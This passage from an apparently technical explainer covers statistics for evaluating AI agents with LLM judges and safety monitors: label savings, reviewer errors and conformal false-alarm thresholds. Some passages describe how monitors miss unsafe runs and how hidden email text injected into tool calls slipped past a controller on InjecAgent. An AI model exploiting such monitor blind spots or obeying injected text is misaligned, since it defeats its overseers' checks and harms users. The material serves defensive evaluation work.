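Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with a rival, using a random 10% of the votes as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with tuned PPI. But by the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 0.26 wide or less, so the judges, whose $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46, appear to have saved no labels.

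### Why the saving is usually less than half

A better formula would not help much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that with yes/no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can multiply the value of a label by more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$. They then show how small $\rho^2$ must be when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. Let $b$ be the model's true score and $A$ the share of its outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. Then

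$$0.5 \le A \le b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le \tfrac12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} \le 2.$$

If the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the evaluated model's score, no unbiased method can save more than half the human labels, however many cases the judge grades.

Dorner and colleagues were considering new models, which may be better than any available judge. But the condition also holds when failures are rare. If an agent behaves safely in 99.9% of sessions, a judge meets the condition unless it is right more than 99.9% of the time, largely regardless of which model is more capable.

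A saving of one half is also a limit that real judges only approach. Take a model that scores 0.90 and a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time. The most useful such judge fails every wrong answer and makes all its mistakes on correct ones, and even then $\rho^2$ is 0.44. Now take the judge in the middle column of the table, which is right 85% of the time on correct and wrong answers alike. It passes 78% of answers, so

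$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.90 \times 0.10 \times 0.70^2}{0.78 \times 0.22} \approx 0.26,$$

and the team saves about a quarter of its labels, needing 103 where people alone would need 138.

A judge saves fewer labels when it shares the new model's mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the new model gets right everything the judge would, and more. Then whenever the model is wrong, the judge would choose the same wrong answer, so it marks that answer correct. Dorner and colleagues show that $\rho^2$ is then at most 1/9, so the judge saves no more than 11% of the labels.

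### High agreement, low correlation

A judge can agree with people most of the time and still save no human labels. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct, and a judge passes 90% of them at random. It agrees with the truth 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and its pass rate matches the model's accuracy. But its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct, so $\rho$ is zero. The team can't rely on the matching pass rate, because confirming the match would take as many human labels as estimating the accuracy directly. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%.

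$J$ is a better guide than agreement, because for any judge better than chance, $\rho^2$ is at most $J$. Mistral Large has an estimated $J$ of 0.09 on biology questions, so it could save at most about 9% of the labels. But even a judge with a high $J$ saves few labels when failures are rare. The judge in the right-hand column of the table has a $J$ of 0.75 and saves 46% of the labels when one session in ten is harmful. When one in a thousand is harmful, its $\rho^2$ drops to 0.012, and it saves about 1%.

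In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, a judge's verdicts could rarely save more than half the labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they marked each model's answers once against the answer key and once against the judge's own answers, then calculated the best possible factor from the correlation between the two sets of marks. With GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the factor exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4 judged six models, and the factor came close to two for some but never exceeded it.

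Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped in every case. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above two for a model about 5 points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more accurate. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a team uses. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports a similarly disappointing result. It supplemented 200 human labels with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which passed too many wrong outputs, and concluded that a poorly calibrated judge may add data without reducing uncertainty much.

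### How many cases the judge should grade

Kim turns the correlation into a rule for planning a study. The judge grades all $N$ cases, and people then label a random subset. The estimator predicts a human label for every case and corrects the predictions using the labelled cases, each weighted by the inverse of its selection probability. This estimator is doubly robust, meaning it remains valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. Because the team sets the selection probabilities, a bad judge cannot bias the result.

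If people would need $n^*$ labels without a judge, Kim's formula, rearranged, gives the number they need with one:

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

For example, with $n^* = 200$ and $\rho^2 = 0.7$, 65 labels are enough if the judge grades 2,000 cases, and 92 if it grades 400. The number of labels needed never falls below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here, however many cases the judge grades.

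Having fewer judged answers increases the number of labels needed far less than it did with Rogan-Gladen. For the judge in the left-hand column of the table, the formula gives about 215 labels with 10,000 judged answers and about 240 with 1,000. Rogan-Gladen needed 590 and 5,200.

The plan depends on knowing $\rho^2$ in advance, usually from a small pilot. If the team assumes 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, its 65 labels are equivalent to 106 labels rather than 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of $\rho^2$.

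### Choosing which cases people label

The limit of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ assumes that people label a random sample, so a team may beat it by choosing which cases to label. The simplest design is stratified sampling. The team sorts cases into groups by the judge's score, labels the same fraction of each group, and averages the human labels, weighting each group by its size. With only a pass group and a fail group, this is as precise as tuned PPI in large samples and doesn't require fitting $\lambda$.

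Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much PPI-style corrections add to grouping cases by score. They used existing labelled datasets and revealed each human label only when a method selected that case. With ten score groups and labels on a quarter of the cases, the best correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%. Grouping by score had already used most of the information in the judge's verdicts, so the savings from the two methods can't simply be added together.

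Labelling some groups more heavily than others can save more. The standard rule is to label each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. With a pass group and a fail group, and writing $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity, this multiplies the number of labels that people alone would need by

$$\left(\sqrt{q_1(1-q_0)}+\sqrt{(1-q_1)\,q_0}\right)^2.$$

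For the judge that is right 85% of the time in both classes, this is 0.51, so 71 labels are enough where tuned PPI needed 103. For the judge in the 200-transcript example, it is 0.40, and 56 labels are enough instead of 74. About 31% of those 56 labels go to flagged sessions, which make up 12.5% of all sessions.

The formula no longer includes the base rate, but the normal approximation behind it breaks down when failures are rare. Suppose one session in a thousand is harmful and the team wants to estimate that rate to within 0.05 percentage points. The formula cuts the labels needed from about 15,400 to 6,200. Some 4,300 of these would go to sessions that the judge did not flag, and about one of those sessions would be harmful. The estimate would depend heavily on whether the sample happened to include that one session.

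Even when outcomes are common, the team has to know where human verdicts vary. Liu and colleagues found that unequal labelling sometimes increased the error, because the judge was confident about cases on which human verdicts varied a lot. They also tried learning the allocation from a pilot, moderated by the judge's scores. This beat using the scores alone for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight setups with human preferences. On the question-answering systems, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They advise starting with equal fractions.

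A team can also group cases by topic. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate $\lambda$ in each group and proves that in large samples this never does worse than a single weight. It helps when the judge is good at some topics and bad at others. In one of Kim's examples, two groups of 500 cases have a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 and 0.3. The best plan labels 33 cases in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in all, compared with about 101 at a uniform rate. Across Kim's examples, the saving from unequal rates ranged from about 2% to 12.9%. Dorner and colleagues checked whether the limit of two still held within each of MMLU's 57 subjects. No subject exceeded it when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but six did when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

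Active labelling goes further by giving each case its own probability of being labelled. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show that the best probability is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that case, up to a cut-off above which the case is always labelled. On Chatbot Arena, their method reached a typical error of 5 points for about 40% of the cost of using the expensive rater throughout. However, the expensive rater there was Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a person, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to imitate it. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, active labelling was only slightly better than labelling cases at random and combining those labels with the judge's scores.

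Much of the remaining gain depends on knowing when the judge is likely to be wrong, and asking the judge how confident it is doesn't reliably show this. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had a model predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description made its predictions almost perfect. Sending the cases with the lowest stated confidence to experts worked no better than choosing cases at random. Lail then tried a statistical model that separates the judge's ignorance from real disagreement among people, which more labels cannot remove. On sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, choosing pairs by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, but choosing the pairs with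 the fewest labels so far worked about as well.

Most of these methods also assume that earlier answers don't influence which cases people see next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings where they do, such as a leaderboard that uses past votes to choose which two models to compare.

### Assuming the judge's error rates

If a team already knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it could escape the limit altogether. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that the variance would then be

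$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n + \rho^2 N},$$

so each judged case would be worth $\rho^2$ of a human label. With the judge in the left-hand column of the table, about 900 judged answers would reach the 5-point margin with no human labels at all.

Wrong assumptions about the judge's error rates bias the estimate, and judging more sessions doesn't remove that bias. Suppose one session in a thousand is harmful, and the judge catches 80% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. It flags 5.075% of sessions. A team that believes the false-alarm rate is 4.5% would estimate that 0.76% of sessions are harmful, more than seven times the true share. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, mistakes about the false-alarm rate matter much more than mistakes about sensitivity.

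In practice, the method assumes only that each error rate lies within a range estimated from the same human labels. This makes the estimate slightly biased but less noisy. On toxic comments and chatbot safety, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned PPI, and by up to about 30% with cases also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels. However, the theory covers fixed assumptions about the error rates, not ranges estimated from labels that the method then reuses.

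### Tasks where judging is easier than doing

The factor-two theorem doesn't apply if the judge is right more often than the model it grades. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit on PPI rises from 2 to $2/\varepsilon$. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each human label as useful as 20 without the judge.

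Real savings would be smaller but still large. If a model is right 70% of the time and the judge is right 97% of the time on correct and wrong answers alike, $\rho^2$ is 0.86, and 44 labels can replace 323. The savings shrink as the model improves. When the model is also right 97% of the time, the same judge saves 47% of the labels.

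## What if the trusted labels are wrong?

The formulas for correcting a judge all treat the human verdict as the truth. If reviewers make mistakes, the corrections reproduce them. Adding more labels of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error.

### How labelling errors distort the numbers

Suppose a reviewer and a judge each get 5% of yes/no cases wrong, independently of each other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on

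$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

of cases. A team that trusts the reviewer will therefore think the judge is nearly twice as bad as it is. Even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong 5% of the time. If the team knows the reviewer's error rate $e_h$, it can recover the judge's rate $e_j$ from the disagreement rate $d$:

$$e_j = \frac{d - e_h}{1 - 2e_h}$$

This works only if the reviewer's errors and the judge's errors are independent. If both accept the same confident but misleading summary, they will agree, and the judge will look more accurate than it is.

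Reviewers' errors do more damage when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, and reviewers catch all of them but also wrongly flag 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones. That adds 99 false flags, so about half of the 199 "harmful" labels are wrong, although the reviewers were right about 99% of sessions.

Measured against these labels, a perfect monitor appears to miss half of all harmful sessions. With the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of the sessions labelled harmful, the monitor has to flag about 80 of the 99 harmless sessions mislabelled as harmful. If those sessions score like other harmless ones, the monitor will raise an alarm on about 80% of harmless traffic. The estimated base rate is 2% instead of the true 1%, and neither Rogan-Gladen nor PPI corrects this error. With these reviewers, a model that never fails would pass the 299-output certification test for a 1% failure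 limit only 5% of the time.

Harmful transcripts mislabelled as harmless distort the measured false-alarm rate. If 6% of the transcripts METR presumes harmless are actually harmful, as METR expects, a perfect monitor would flag them and appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

In the example with 10,000 sessions, a second reviewer could correct most of the false labels by checking only the 199 flagged sessions, which adds about 2% more verdicts. If this reviewer also catches every harmful session and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, independently of the first, about 101 sessions stay flagged and only about one of them is harmless.

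### Mistakes and judgement calls

A team can reduce careless errors by asking several people about each case. If three reviewers are each wrong on 5% of cases, independently, their majority verdict is wrong on only 0.7%. Measured against that verdict, a judge with a true error rate of 5% appears to have an error rate of 5.7%. But taking the majority doesn't help if all three reviewers have misread the guidelines in the same way.

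Some cases have more than one defensible verdict. If 60% of qualified people would call a reply manipulative and 40% would not, asking a hundred of them gives a better estimate of the split, but it doesn't make the 40% wrong. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) allow for this by modelling human ratings as varying randomly around an underlying score.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when raters have to give one verdict even though they find several reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% call it not toxic. If nobody in the second group would also accept "toxic", 40% of all raters consider that verdict reasonable. If 30% of the second group would accept it, the share is 58%. A platform that removes comments when at least half of raters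 find "toxic" reasonable should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, but the raters' single verdicts are the same in both cases.

Judges also differ in how they choose when more than one verdict is reasonable. When rating the fluency of summaries, a judge that gave the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. A judge and a person may therefore give different verdicts on the same item even when both consider the same verdicts reasonable.

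Guerdan and colleagues measured the effect on the choice of judge using eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks, each with at least three human ratings per item. They asked each model ten times per item for a single verdict, and ten times for every verdict it considered reasonable. For each of several measures of agreement with people, they took the judge that scored best and checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was. When the task was rating the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one agreement measure, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been the best choice. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs. In a separate experiment on toxic comments with five judges, the usual approach led to choosing a judge that performed 34% worse than the best one. The project's code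 page, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, gives an example in which the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth when people had to give single verdicts.

The human data contained only single verdicts, so the researchers simulated which other verdicts people would have accepted, using the range they had seen among the judges. The experiments therefore show that relying on forced verdicts can lead to choosing the wrong judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

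The simplest remedy is to write the missing rule into the instructions, as Dubois and colleagues did for indirect refusals. Another is to add a "maybe" option and define when to use it. If a team has already collected single verdicts, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small subset. With 100 paired ratings, their method chose judges almost as well as it did with complete information.

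### The alternative annotator test

When there is no agreed truth, a team can still test whether a judge is as good as one more human labeller. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this. It requires at least three people to label a random sample of 50 to 100 cases, or 150 to 300 labels in total if three people each label every case.

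The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person and the judge with the remaining people. For yes/no labels, whoever matches more of the remaining people does better on that case, and a tie counts for both. Let $a_j$ be the share of cases on which the judge does at least as well as person $j$, and $b_j$ the share on which person $j$ does at least as well as the judge. The judge "wins" against person $j$ if a paired t-test supports

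$$a_j > b_j - \varepsilon$$

after a correction for testing several people. It passes overall if it wins against at least half of them. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. So a judge can pass against experts while being somewhat worse than they are.

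The test was run on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. With an allowance of 0.2, the best model for a dataset usually passed with fewer than 100 cases, and in half of the datasets with fewer than 50. With an allowance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150. On three datasets, the best model failed no matter how many cases were used.

These numbers could be too low for a judge that is only as good as the labellers. Suppose the judge and a person are tied on 70% of cases and each does better on 15%. The t-test then needs about 46 cases to give the judge an 80% chance of winning against that one person if the allowance is 0.2, and about 185 if it is 0.1, before the correction for multiple tests.

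Whether a judge passes depends on the people it is compared with. In one dataset, eight crowd workers labeled the relationship between pairs of words and agreed with one another only 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed, though it matched the majority on 39% of cases. More often, disagreement between people makes the comparison noisy, which causes the judge to fail. When the test used random subsets of three of these workers and 100 cases, Gemini won against only 15% of people on average.

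The test is also a poor fit for rare failures. Suppose three experts correctly label all of the 200 transcripts, 20 of which are harmful. A judge that never flags anything ties with each expert on 180 transcripts and loses on 20. The gap of 0.10 is well within the allowed 0.2, so this useless judge passes. In a similar case, experts rating summaries for consistency gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B did much better than the other models, apparently because it gave the top score about as often. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting cases to correct for this imbalance, but a team that cares about missed harm should measure the miss rate directly.

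The original test needs people who have labelled many of the same cases. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it for projects where each person labels only a few. In simulations, the adapted test passed a worse model less than 5% of the time, but it needed more cases when the labels were yes/no or when few people had labelled each case.

### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

A team with a fixed budget can buy many quick verdicts or fewer careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice for training a classifier. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B first on cheap labels and then on accurate ones, and assumed that an accurate label costs ten times as much. The best mix depended on the budget, shown here as the number of accurate labels it would buy:

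| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A small budget buys too few accurate labels to improve the model much, while the same money buys ten times as many cheap labels, which are still roughly right overall. As the budget grows, additional cheap labels improve the model less, and accurate ones become better value. Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a general-knowledge test after training on ten accurate examples, so accurate labels may become better value at much smaller budgets for today's judges.

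The cheap labels came from a small language model, and hurried people's mistakes may follow a different pattern. The accuracy figures also come from a test set with accurate labels. A model trained on noisy labels can become more accurate than those labels, but a team that tests it on equally noisy labels can't see this, so cheap labels are more useful for training a judge than for measuring its accuracy.

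### When to label a case twice

Whether a second label on an old case is worth more than a label on a new one depends on what the team wants to know. Suppose it wants the average verdict that people would give. With $n$ cases and $k$ verdicts on each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much cases differ from one another and $\sigma_w^2$ how much people differ about the same case. For a fixed number of verdicts, this is always smallest with one verdict per case. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) considers a budget of 250 judgements, spent either on 250 cases with one vote each or on 50 cases with five. Suppose 95% of people would say yes to a tenth of the cases, and 5% would say yes to the rest. The margin of error is then 4.3 points with 250 cases and 8.0 points with 50.

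A second verdict on the same case can be worthwhile if cases are expensive to produce. If producing a case costs as much as $c$ verdicts, the best number of verdicts per case is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$. In the same example, if an agent run costs as much as ten verdicts, the best number is two or three.

For choosing between two judges, labeling new cases is also more efficient than having more reviewers label the same cases, as long as reviewers' errors are independent of the judges' errors. Such errors shrink the measured gap between the judges but don't change which one is ahead. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the team needs about 23% more cases than it would with perfect labels. Using the majority verdict of three reviewers would remove most of that noise, but would take 2.5 times as many verdicts in total as using single labels. Even with much less reliable reviewers,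 it would take at least a third more verdicts than single labels.

These calculations assume that the verdicts are independent. In practice one person labels many cases, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. That strictness averages out only with more raters, not with more cases from the same rater. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, for reliable significance tests on a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per case rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for raters' habits.

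Labeling more cases doesn't remove the bias that reviewers' errors introduce into an estimate of how often a judge is wrong. If the judge and each reviewer are wrong 5% of the time, using the majority of three verdicts per case gives a better estimate than using a single verdict once the team has about 40 verdicts in total. With 300 verdicts, the estimate is typically off by 4.8 percentage points with single verdicts and 2.4 with majorities of three.

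An option that takes even less work is to have a careful reviewer recheck only the cases where the judge and the first reviewer disagree. Those are 9.5% of cases in this example. If the second review is always right, the estimated error rate becomes 4.75%, very close to the true 5%.

The judge model and the reviewers disagree on only 13 of the 200 transcripts, made up of nine apparent false alarms and four apparent misses. Suppose a careful second look finds that three of the nine were harmful after all. The base rate rises from 10% to 11.5%, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 3.4%, and the miss rate falls from 20% to 17%. However, rechecking only the disagreements can only correct the numbers in the judge's favour, because it never finds cases that both got wrong. To look for harm that both missed, the team could also review a random 30 of the 171 transcripts that both called harmless.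 Even if all 30 were harmless, the team couldn't rule out at 95% confidence that as many as 14 of the 171 were harmful.

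## What does a statistical guarantee on a threshold promise?

A team can use a corrected average to estimate how often its agent misbehaves, but it needs a threshold on the monitor's scores to decide what to do about a particular session. The team usually also wants a guarantee for that threshold, such as false alarms on at most 5% of harmless sessions. Trusted labels can support this guarantee without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. The guarantee has a stronger and a weaker form, and the weaker one leaves more room for bad luck than its wording suggests. From here on, we assume that the labels are correct.

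### Limiting the expected false-alarm rate

Suppose a monitor has scored $n$ harmless sessions with trusted labels. If these sessions and the next harmless one are exchangeable and no scores tie, the next session's score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking.

Now let the team set its threshold at the fifth-highest labelled score and raise an alarm only above it, so that four labelled sessions would have caused false alarms. The new session causes one only if it ranks in the top five of all $n+1$, and the chance of that is $5/(n+1)$. With $k$ false alarms in calibration, the chance is $(k+1)/(n+1)$. To keep the expected false-alarm rate at or below a target $\alpha$, the team picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

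$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 100 harmless sessions and a 5% target, the threshold can allow four false alarms in those sessions, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 5/101, or 4.95%. Allowing a fifth would raise the expected rate to 6/101, or 5.9%.

The rule is slightly stricter than matching the observed rate to the target. In the 200-transcript example, the model flagged 9 of 180 harmless sessions, which is exactly 5%. But the rule adds one to both counts, and 10/181 is 5.5%, so the team has to raise the threshold until the model flags only eight of those sessions.

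This is the simplest case of conformal risk control. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general theorem, which covers any loss $L$ between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold $t$ becomes more cautious. The loss might be the severity of the harm that a monitor misses. The condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + 1\right) \le \alpha.$$

If the team could also see the loss on the next case, it would choose the least cautious threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. Exchangeability makes the next case no different from the others, so its expected loss at that threshold would also be at most $\alpha$. The team can't see that loss, so the rule assumes the worst value, 1. This can only make the threshold more cautious, and more caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

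Tied scores don't invalidate the guarantee if the monitor raises an alarm only strictly above the threshold, but they can leave much of the allowed false-alarm rate unused. Suppose a judge scores sessions from 1 to 10, and of 100 harmless sessions, one scores 10 and seven score 9. Raising an alarm at 9 or above would give eight false alarms, too many for a 5% target. The team can therefore raise alarms only at 10, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of at most 2%.

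### How far the true rate can stray

The 4.95% in the example is an average over all the sets of 100 sessions that the team might have drawn. The team draws only one set and applies the resulting threshold to every later session. If the labelled sessions happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low for as long as the team uses it.

For continuous scores, the spread is known exactly. Pick a harmless session at random and ask what share of harmless traffic scores above it. That share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true false-alarm rate $q$ at the $r$-th highest of $n$ scores therefore behaves like the $r$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(r,\,n-r+1)$ distribution. With $k$ false alarms in calibration, $r$ is $k+1$. The true rate is above $\alpha$ exactly when no more than $k$ of the $n$ uniform numbers fall below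 $\alpha$, so

$$\Pr(q>\alpha) = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

If a threshold is set so that four of 100 calibration sessions are false alarms, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% in about 44% of calibration draws and 8% in about 9%. The middle 90% of draws give rates from 2.0% to 8.9%. A team with 100,000 harmless sessions a month might plan for 5,000 false alarms and get 8,900, even if it made no mistakes.

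Adding labels makes large overshoots rarer, but not overshoots in general. With 1,000 harmless sessions, the rule permits 49 false alarms, and the true false-alarm rate still exceeds 5% in about 48% of draws. It exceeds 6% in about 8% of draws, compared with 28% for 100 sessions.

### Limiting the rate for most calibration sets

A team that wants to rely on its own threshold can require the probability in the last formula to be at most a small number $\delta$, such as 5%. The true rate then stays within the target for at least 95% of possible calibration sets. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) developed this high-probability form of risk control for general losses. For false alarms, the team needs only the binomial formula. With 100 sessions and a 5% target, the probability of exceeding the target is 3.7% if the team allows one false alarm in calibration and 11.8%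 if it allows two, so it can allow only one.

| Harmless sessions | False alarms permitted, expected rate | False alarms permitted, 95% confidence | Average true rate under the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 180 | 8 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 | 3.9% |

The last column shows the drawback of the stronger guarantee. With 100 labels, a team that can tolerate 5% ends up at 2% on average, and the higher threshold will let through some harmful sessions that a lower one would have caught. When Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on LLM monitors, the stricter one caught fewer unsafe outputs. They suggest it for settings where a single violation would have serious consequences and labels are plentiful.

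The two rules also differ in how few labels they can work with at all. The most cautious threshold that the data can support is the highest harmless score in the calibration set, which means no false alarms in calibration. For the expected rate, setting $k=0$ gives $1/(n+1)\le\alpha$. For the high-probability rule, only the first term of the sum remains, so the condition is $(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that both are negative, gives

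$$n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, the smallest usable numbers of harmless cases are:

| Target false-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rate | 19 | 99 | 999 |
| 95% confidence | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |

With fewer labels than this, the only threshold that meets the guarantee is one that never raises an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, encountered this problem with a monitor for web agents. Only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration, but a 10% false-alarm target at 95% confidence requires 29. Gao's procedure did not set a threshold, although it could have reported a false-alarm rate of zero.

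These minimum sample sizes are poor choices in practice. If a team calibrates a threshold on 19 harmless sessions for an expected false-alarm rate of 5%, there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) showed that conformal methods provide a high-probability guarantee without modification. The threshold with four false alarms in 100 keeps the true false-alarm rate below 8.9% at 95% confidence, so a team can keep that threshold and state this weaker promise. But Gao points out that the high-probability rule requires independent cases, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

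### What neither rule covers

Both rules limit false alarms, but neither guarantees that a monitor catches harm. A monitor that assigned every session a random number would satisfy either rule, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it would catch 5% of harmful sessions. Real monitors can do worse. One of Gao's monitors ranked unsafe runs above safe ones 92% of the time, yet at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of 38 cases that contained an unsafe run.

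A team that mainly fears misses can calibrate on harmful sessions instead. With the 20 harmful sessions in the 200-transcript example, the lowest miss rate the team can guarantee is 1/21, or 4.8%, in expectation and 13.9% at 95% confidence. Either guarantee requires setting the threshold just below the lowest-scoring harmful session, and neither limits false alarms.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular session or user. If 5% of harmless sessions come from security researchers whose work always looks suspicious, the monitor can flag all of those sessions and no other harmless ones, and still meet a 5% false-alarm target. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) notes that exact conditional guarantees, which would hold for each particular case, are known to be impossible for continuous quantities without further assumptions.

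The guarantee also depends on what the team counts as one case. Suppose the team calibrates on single steps of an agent's work, with 5% false alarms per step, and a session has ten steps. If false alarms on different steps are independent, a harmless session has about a 40% chance of at least one ($1-0.95^{10}$). Gao addresses this by taking the highest score in each whole unit of work, so that each unit contributes one number. If the unit is a session, the $n$ in the formulas is the number of sessions, and labelling more steps of the same session doesn't increase it.

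### Separate promises for separate groups

If a group makes up a share $p$ of all cases, an overall error rate of $\alpha$ allows that group an error rate as high as $\alpha/p$. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this for agents that call tools in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. A payment call has an amount, a destination account and perhaps a credential. Hidden text in an email may try to change any of these, and a controller decides which values to let through. An attacker who changes the account does far more damage than one who changes the wording of a message, but destinations were about 12% of the fields in their data. An overall limit of 1% could therefore allow about 8% of destinations to be wrong.

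Something close to the worst case happened on the InjecAgent benchmark. With a single threshold set for a 10% limit, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the controller let through every destination that an attacker had changed.

Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of field, using a separate calibration set. With $n_r$ labelled fields, the smallest limit a type can support in expectation is $1/(n_r+1)$. Destinations had 145 to 531 labelled fields per model, enough for a 1% limit. Credentials had between 0 and 22 in each calibration split and about 91 across all six models. At 95% confidence, a 1% limit needs about 300, and 91 can support a limit of roughly 3%. The researchers pooled credentials with destinations and commands and met the 1% limit for the pool, but that does not guarantee a 1% limit for credentials alone.

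If the promises for $G$ groups must all hold together with 95% confidence, each group can use only a share of the permitted 5% risk. With equal shares, the minimum number of labels is

$$G \times \frac{\log(\delta/G)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

with the number for each group rounded up. For five groups and a 5% target, that is 90 harmless cases per group and 450 in all, instead of 59. For a 1% target it is 459 per group and 2,295 in all, instead of 299. Most of the increase comes from needing a separate set for each group, and dividing the risk adds about half as much again.

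Sampling at random from all harmless sessions requires far more labels when a group is small. If a group makes up 2% of harmless sessions, the team would have to label about 4,500 random harmless sessions to find 90 from that group. The team needs fewer labels if it samples at random within each group, and the guarantee still holds because it applies to each group separately.

Separate thresholds can also make the system less useful. In replayed agent runs, switching from a single threshold to Rahman and colleagues' method cut successful attacks from 6% to zero. But task success fell from 27% to 10%, counting a blocked call as a failed task.

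### When a judge may act without a human

A team can use the same arithmetic to decide which cases a judge may settle alone. The judge reports a confidence with each verdict. If the confidence is above a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the case goes to a person or a stronger model. The team wants a guarantee about the verdicts that stand, for example that people would agree with at least 90% of them.

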